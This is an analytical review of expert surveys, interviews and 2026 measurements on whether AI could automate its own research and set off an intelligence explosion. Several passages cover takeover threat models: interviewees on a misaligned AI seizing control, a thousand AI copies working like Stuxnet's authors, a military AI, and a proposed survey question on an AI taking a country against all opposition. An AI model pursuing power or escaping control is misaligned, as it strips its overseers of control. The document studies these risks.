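The models and stories described so far come mostly from people who already took an intelligence explosion seriously. Surveys reach a wider group, including researchers who work on translation or robots and may rarely think about the subject.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) used almost the same questions with a new group of authors from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a third round from October 2023, which covered five conferences and a journal.

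Respondents imagined a future with "high-level machine intelligence", in which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Randomly assigned groups then answered different questions about what would follow.

One group rated how likely a short version of Good's argument was to be "broadly correct". In that version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A second group estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. A third estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions after the same periods.

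| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Median: the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Median: dramatically faster progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Median: dramatically faster progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median: AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
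| Median: AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These median answers about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived barely changed in seven years, although ChatGPT appeared between the second survey and the third. Respondents did expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, giving it an even chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

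The median answer doesn't show how deeply respondents were divided over the argument. In 2016, half of them thought it "unlikely" (24%) or "quite unlikely" (26%, the most common answer) to be correct, while 21% answered "about even", 17% "likely" and 12% "quite likely".

The median estimate was 10% for vastly superhuman AI within two years, so the median for a takeoff of days or months could be at most 10%. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given the same median in 2012 and 2013, although they had started from a much weaker machine. Estimates again varied widely. In 2016 a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, and another quarter gave 1% or less.

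These answers are hard to apply to the first AGI, because they concern machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including wiring a house and performing surgery. An AGI only has to be good at intellectual work, so it might arrive years earlier, and any intelligence explosion might be over before anyone built a machine that met the survey's definition. Machines that did meet it could run their own power stations and chip factories, so they would have overcome the main obstacle to doing without people.

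### Do researchers think researchers drive progress?

In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked what had caused the past decade's progress in AI. Respondents considered how progress would have changed if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding or progress in algorithms. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least, but still substantially.

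No other large survey has come so close to asking whether human teams drive progress. The answers suggest that researchers see their own work as one of several inputs, and not the most important. If they are right, replacing them with a much larger number of machines would speed up AI less than that number suggests, because chips and data would still be scarce. But losing half the researchers is very different from gaining a thousand times as many, so the answers may not apply to that case. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because so many answered 0% or 100%.

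### Contradictory answers

In 2023, a group of respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

The contradiction in the 2016 answers applies to AI research. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years, but their median estimates for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had been undergraduates. If the longer estimates are right, people will still be doing AI research long after machines can drive lorries and perform surgery.

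Other differences in wording changed the answers almost as much. In 2023, people who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while for people who gave probabilities for fixed years the figure was 34 years. One group gave a median chance of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave 10% to the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, although that is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause it.

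Some of the predicted dates also now look too late. Respondents in 2016 gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, within about 34 years. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad only nine years later. The Olympiad is for school pupils, so the comparison is imperfect, but the estimate now looks far too long. That is a reason to distrust the respondents' dates, but it doesn't show whether they were also too cautious about what happens after machines can do everything.

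The people who answered may differ from those who didn't. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and nine years in the field, compared with 4,500 citations and 11 years for a sample of those who did not respond. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, and neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence. But in each of the three rounds, at least 79% of the people invited did not take part, and their views on intelligence explosions are unknown.

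### One worry each

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to the whole approach. They argued that knowing how to build AI doesn't make researchers especially good at predicting its effects, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They noted that an organisation focused on existential risk had run the surveys.

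In mid-2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take a survey of their own, and analysed 4,260 replies, or 4.3% of the number invited. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey.

Only 3.4% of the answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit.

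O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a potential superintelligence. The question can't really support that conclusion, because it measures what people worry about most, not what they think could happen. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Fear of a takeover could also be counted under other headings, such as alignment and control (4%) or disempowerment (1%).

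In the same survey, which did not define AGI for respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, AGI would require new ideas, but their answer leaves open whether a person or a machine would find them.

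### Since 2023

Nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample the intelligence-explosion question since 2023. More recent studies have used panels of selected forecasters. In a pilot, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events, to estimate how much AI progress would speed up in several hypothetical situations.

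METR ran its pilot jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs a larger panel of AI experts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of questions about how AI will affect AI R&D, meant partly to test whether that effect could set off an explosion of capabilities. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. A terrorist with an AI-designed virus could cause such a catastrophe, so even a high probability would not be a forecast of an AI takeover.

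Chan and colleagues' paper, in effect a joint statement, shows that some leading AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously. Like other papers by well-known researchers, it is no substitute for a survey, because it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Interviews with 8, 5 and 17 people

Interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, which multiple-choice surveys don't allow. Field and colleagues, who interviewed AI researchers in 2025, describe two small earlier interview studies. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about the tasks that make up AI research and when machines would be able to do them. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five researchers to imagine that AI R&D was fully automated, then discussed what would limit progress and where the extra thinking would help most. Both studies were about abilities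 and bottlenecks, not about who would end up in control.

Another set of interviews, published in 2024, did cover the question of control. The interviewer asked 17 AI safety specialists what the first human-level AI would look like and how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the large language models of the time, with some improvements and added tools, and four expected something quite different. Four thought that progress would become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. The rest did not address it, so these numbers don't show what the whole group thought.

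Even people who expected a fast takeoff disagreed about how fast it would be. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought it highly plausible that the world would go from working roughly as before to having superhuman AI systems out of control in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years.

Seven of the 17 accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI might take over, and two explicitly argued against it. Two people discussed whether one AI or many would end up in control, and both thought a single AI was more likely.

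Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, answered the objection that an AI is only a brain in a vat by asking people to imagine what a thousand copies of themselves could do if they worked constantly. He guessed that no more than 100 people had made Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and he pointed out that individual humans have come close to taking over continents. Stuxnet is a fair example of how much damage a small, skilled group can do, but the conquerors are a weaker example because they had armies of people who chose, or at least agreed, to follow them.

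Two other researchers imagined takeovers in which the AI had human help. Alex Turner thought that if an AI took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and thought a military AI was the most likely to carry it out, because people would already have given it weapons.

### Twenty-five researchers on automated research

Field and colleagues carried out the most thorough of these studies. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at what Field and colleagues counted as the leading AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Four used to work at one of these companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

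Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews the reason was that faster AI progress would make every other risk worse, and in 17 that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 had such doubts and still named automated research as a top risk.

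The sample can't show that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Some of those contacts came from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Krueger, who supervised it, had previously found a takeoff of less than a month highly plausible. Field and colleagues did, however, look for people who disagreed.

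The participants also heard a broad definition of automated research, which covered any AI system that could "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models. A good coding assistant already does this, so a person could worry about such systems without expecting a laboratory to run with no human staff.

Seventeen participants described a similar path to full automation, which Field and colleagues divide into three stages. At first, AI tools make researchers faster but still need people to check their work. Next, AI handles parts of a project by itself while people decide the project's direction. Finally, AI does all of the research, from idea to result. One professor expected that at this point "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove people from the process.

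A researcher at a leading company thought everything depended on whether a model could judge its own answers. Until recently, models couldn't even rank them. Once models can judge their answers well enough, the researcher argued, "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" will disappear. People currently decide which results to believe and what to try next, so this amounts to claiming that AI could do research unaided.

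Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for machines. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones rather than producing them. As a PhD student explained, most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. The most valuable ideas are exceptional, but machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

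If the student is right, companies could automate nearly all the programming and still need people to choose the experiments. The research would go faster, but AI would not be doing it unaided. However, the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two, so someone can doubt that AI will have great ideas and still expect a lot of progress from ordinary ones.

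Other constraints came up less often. Participants raised computing power in eleven interviews and data in five. Some thought companies could solve the shortage of computing power by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion.

A company researcher thought that automated research had already begun and was like an increase in the supply of labour, and rejected the idea that somebody will one day switch on a self-improving machine. Hall similarly pictured machines gradually joining a research community.

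### Keeping the best model at home

The interviews also covered whether a company would share a model that could speed up AI research. This affects whether the first AGI could get far ahead. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government.

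In 12 interviews, the reason given for secrecy was that selling the model would help competitors. In ten, it was that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might produce AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which is more than most customers would pay for the same computing.

The most common argument on the other side was financial. A startup founder said people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. A company researcher argued, much as Hall did, that AI companies know little about other industries and would gain more by trading with them than by trying to automate everything alone. The same researcher thought that if a company did keep such a model to itself, the government would intervene and the FBI would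 raid the company.

A company could also do both, selling small, cheap models while keeping to itself the large one that trained them. Customers and rivals would then see only part of its lead.

### Company and academic researchers

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

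Participants gave several reasons for the difference. A former company researcher said that insiders had seen how fast models improved and had seen one objection after another turn out false. Managers at the companies encourage talk of recursive self-improvement, while an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", as a PhD student put it. A company researcher thought that academics might also fear for their funding.

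Company and academic researchers both have reasons to believe what suits them. Companies can raise money by promising explosive progress, and people like to think their own project will change the world. Academics build careers on finding flaws in other people's claims, and they have seen the field's promises fail for decades. If company researchers are right, most of the important research could also happen in places academics can't enter.

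Participants at the companies said that strong believers often leave universities to work there. Company researchers may therefore have been confident before they joined, or they may have become confident because of what they saw there. The four former employees could help show which explanation is right, since they have seen the companies from the inside and no longer answer to managers there. Their views were mixed, but four people are too few to settle the question, and some may still own shares.

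The split may be specific to the leading companies. In O'Donovan and colleagues' much larger survey, 7% of researchers in firms named hype as their main worry, compared with 4% of those in universities. Most AI researchers in industry don't work at a company that hopes to build the first AGI.

Someone can expect very capable machines soon and still expect steady progress rather than an intelligence explosion. In the 2016 survey, respondents who first went to university in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Yet a Chinese professor told Field and colleagues that people in China doubted an intelligence explosion and that companies there mainly wanted to make money from AI applications.

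Field alone developed the interview categories, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Anthropic's model Claude classified the transcripts for the charts that compare groups. With seven company researchers and nine academics, a few different classifications could change the pattern.

### The question nobody put

Field and colleagues asked 14 main questions, none of them about a single AI taking power. They asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, and described the scenario to those who hadn't. The description covered the automation of research up to the point where the AI improved itself faster than people could follow, but left out the committee, the robot factories and the killing. Participants who found it convincing were therefore agreeing with only the half of the scenario that takes place inside a laboratory.

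Some participants accepted that one project might gain a permanent lead. Six worried that automated research would concentrate power, and one former company researcher feared that the winner would control the future of AI permanently. But they imagined a company, a nation or some other group of people seizing power with AI's help.

AI Impacts came closer to asking about takeover in 2023, when about 650 people estimated how likely at least some of the leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent rated below an even chance. But a system might take such actions and fail, or gain only more computing time. Another question was about AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing people's role in making decisions, but it didn't distinguish one system from many, or a seizure of power from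 a gradual handover.

The estimates of extinction from loss of control have the same problem. A median of 10% could include takeover by a lone AGI, a war between armies of robots, and an economy that slowly stops needing people, and respondents did not say how much of their estimate they assigned to each.

A survey could separate the two claims by asking two questions about a scenario in which a company's AI can do all of the company's research without people. The first is how likely progress would be to become ten times faster within a year. The second is how likely it is that the AI could take control of a major country within that year if its makers, its government and all rival AI systems opposed it and nobody willingly helped. Machine learning experts would have some basis for answering the first question. For the second, the survey would also need to include soldiers, spies and people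 who run electricity grids.

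## 2026: How much of AI research machines now do, and what they do without people

By late 2026, people could check part of the claim about machine research against measurements. AI companies had begun to measure how much of their own R&D their models did, and outside researchers had spent eleven weeks examining one company, Anthropic.

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a company securities filing that the news site Infobae described in October. The company also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Neither figure shows who chose what to write, because both only count code. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct Claude and review its work instead of writing code themselves.

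A second figure measures more directly who does the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate or understate Claude's share. A consistent bias would affect both months, so the steep rise is better evidence than the level, unless the rating model changed in between. People supervised the work that Claude led, so the 26% was not unaided research.

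The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the last few percent could take much longer.

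### From lines of code to research

Before the filing, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had given a smaller figure. It reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

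In July, the METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research the extra code represented. He warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of two things:

output = C^β × N^(1−β)

C is the amount of code the researcher produces, N is the amount of everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues), and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

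That model assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa also tried versions in which code replaces other work poorly or easily, by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution that economists use for computing and researchers.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor replacement) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
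| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 (good replacement) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The answers nearly agree because two effects cancel. If code is a poor replacement for other work (a low σ), researchers would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, and they would spend the time saved on everything else. If code is a good replacement (a high σ), they produce more mainly by spending most of the day on it. The effects cancel only when the amount of code rises about seven- or eightfold. For the later figure of 45 times, the same formulas give a gain of 3.7 times with a σ of 0.5, 6.7 with a σ of 1, and 12 with a σ of 2, so an outsider can infer much less about the gain from the amount of code than a few months earlier.

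Kwa gave several reasons why even 2.8 might be too high. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If the middle of that range is right, Anthropic's real increase would be about 4.4 times. With that figure, another version of Kwa's model, in which AI helps less with important code, gives a research gain of about two times. People also ask AI for programs they would never have written by hand, such as a tool Kwa's colleagues at METR built to diagram which tasks in a project depended on others. Some researchers may also be writing code because it has become fun.

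His central estimate was that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up less, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, in which the pace of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when researchers are 2.8 times as productive, and twice as fast when they are 3.5 times as productive.

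### Asking developers and timing them

A more direct method is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%.

The models of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, and few of the developers had much practice with them, so the slowdown doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now. But the developers believed AI had sped them up when METR's timing showed it had slowed them down, which is still a reason to doubt people's reports of their own gains.

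METR wanted to measure the effect again in 2026, but by then developers disliked working without AI so much that it could not run a proper trial, which requires people to do some tasks without AI. If the keenest AI users refuse to take part, or if participants hold back the tasks for which they most want AI, the trial includes only the developers and tasks that benefit least. It would then probably underestimate the effect by an unknown amount.

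So METR used a survey instead, published in May 2026. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked about value. METR expected the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value, since people may use AI to speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. In response to one version of the value question, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

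Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI that spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain of that size very unlikely. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings.

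Outside the AI laboratories, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. Downloads did not keep up with coding activity either. Someone still has to decide what a program should do, test it and persuade people to use it. AI companies could have the same trouble turning code into better models, but researchers can measure the quality of the models themselves.

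### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had a team equal to about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, the number of employees and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay METR.

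The team tracked the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or other companies may prepare their models more thoroughly for the benchmarks. METR settled on "around twice" and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

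METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster progress. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI accounts for about 72 percentage points of the 90% increase in pace, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

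METR's basis for the 80% is mostly secret. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is believable, since a method that doubles a laboratory's pace would be very valuable to its competitors. But without that evidence, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the number that matters most to the argument about self-improvement.

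Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. It adds that one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Anthropic itself had been more reserved in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below twofold, and it considered a speedup above twofold plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

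The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets the threshold when its progress runs at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

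METR had been just as critical of an earlier version of the argument. In May, it agreed with Anthropic that the model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it did not accept the evidence Anthropic gave. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

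METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting it might do so soon. AI had therefore greatly sped up the human researchers before it could replace them, much as Hall and Christiano had expected.

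### A late jump or a feedback loop

A one-off improvement can also double a company's pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced its reasoning models. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rise sped up by a similar factor. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

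On this account, each of the two companies has sped up only once. That would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes everyone's models, because the industry's record would already include the faster trend. This explanation is a serious alternative to METR's guess about AI's share. METR saw private evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but readers can't tell whether it rules this explanation out.

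Another reader, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a single jump when Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, arrived. The jump fitted the scores quite well, but only if progress also ran about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. dprkay's best guess was that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast. We can't tell which line is right from a few dozen scores with wide error bars. dprkay also noticed that one of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted favoured a different cause, which the company had blacked out as a "redacted non-AI factor".

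Later in November, METR analysed a sudden improvement in how well OpenAI's models predicted text in the first stage of their training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw suggested that the jump came mostly from a backlog of human work. OpenAI had failed for two years to make that stage of training larger, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

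Better tests would help to separate these explanations, but the existing ones are becoming too easy. Anthropic's models already get nearly full marks on many of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later report on publicly available models, found that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

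### What a doubled pace implies

The day after METR's report came out, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the study, published her reading of it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic had written in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Cotra thought it had already done so. She then inferred from the doubled pace what AI must be doing for each researcher.

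AI capability improves through larger training runs and better software. Only software progress has sped up, so it must have sped up by more than overall progress has. If software supplied two thirds of the earlier progress, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If it supplied half, it would have to be three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three.

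Better software, in turn, comes from researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing for experiments has not grown faster, the gain in research labour has to be the square of the gain in software, so a two- to threefold gain in software implies a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra raised her estimate to about ten. She meant that it is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes, not as if each had nine assistants. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

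This is far above Kwa's 2.5, but he was writing about the second quarter, and his formulas give between 3.7 and 12 for the 45-fold increase in code that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the starting pace. If that pace is 1.4 instead of 2, software has to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

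Cotra's larger point was that the gains could compound. If the pace doubled each time Anthropic made what used to be two years' progress, then, starting at twice the old pace, the next two years' worth would take 12 months, the one after that six, then three, and the pace would grow without limit within two years. If the pace stayed at double, the same two years would bring only four years' worth. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence even sooner, within a year. METR's 12 months of scores fit a straight line at the new pace about as well as the start of such an acceleration, so they can't show which is happening.

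### Forecasts from the authors of *AI 2027*

On 10 November the team behind *AI 2027* moved its forecasts much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario. (The multipliers in the scenario count algorithmic progress alone, so they are higher than the equivalent figures for all progress.)

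They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so capable that a company would choose it with no human researchers over the best human team in the world with no AI. This is close to a test for unaided research, though the company might still employ people to direct the AI. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

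They tried several methods.

| What the forecast extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the research gain from each index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simplified model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
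| Their own full model, keeping only runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The methods behind these dates are not independent, so the dates' closeness is weaker support than it looks. Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, and a mistake there would move several dates at once. The earliest date, February 2027, has a further weakness. Less than three months before it was published, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The team then kept only the few runs that had turned out right, and everything happens quickly in those runs. When they also required the runs to match a much smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The team acknowledged that the model had gone wrong somewhere and that they weren't sure where.

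The slowdown in their condition is also a real possibility, and people still decide whether it happens. On 12 September, while METR was working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up.

Some readers were surprised mainly that others had not expected the acceleration. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought it had been obvious for some time and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He found the situation grim but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

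### Sooner is not the same as explosive

Tom Davidson, whose earlier models had made such forecasts possible, was more careful about an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he separated two conclusions that people were treating as one: that AI will soon do all AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating, on a fixed stock of chips, until it reaches superintelligence. He changed his mind strongly about the first and moderately about the second.

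Davidson's reason was that the loop has three links, and METR's report gives more evidence about some than others. The first link, that better models do more research labour, was much stronger than he had thought, because a modest rise in scores had brought a great deal of extra labour. He learned little about the second, that more labour produces more research even though computing for experiments is limited. Anthropic's pace had doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless, but a limit could still appear at several times today's pace. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis.

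The third link is that more research makes better models, and Davidson thought this link was slightly stronger than before. He argued that anyone who denies that AI supplied the extra labour still has to explain why progress sped up. One possible explanation is that research improves models more than people believed, which would also strengthen the loop. Another is that human hiring or computing for experiments also grew faster. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quoted had mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

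Davidson concluded that it "could still go either way". His distinction is the right one for the claim about the first AGI, because predicting when AI research will be fully automated is not the same as predicting when a runaway will happen. But he added that progress would become much faster once machines did all the research, even if it then stopped accelerating.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a note on measuring capabilities. He wrote that recent growth in what models can do had come mainly from algorithmic progress. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

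The first part of this makes the doubled pace easier to explain. If software supplied nine tenths of the old progress, software progress would have to be only 2.1 times as fast to double the total, and Cotra's method would then require between four and five times as much labour before its last adjustment. The first part also means that a laboratory could make a lot of progress without larger training runs. The second part supports those who expect experiments to limit the pace of research. A small final training run can follow thousands of trial runs, and nothing in Kaplan's note suggests that machines could do without those.

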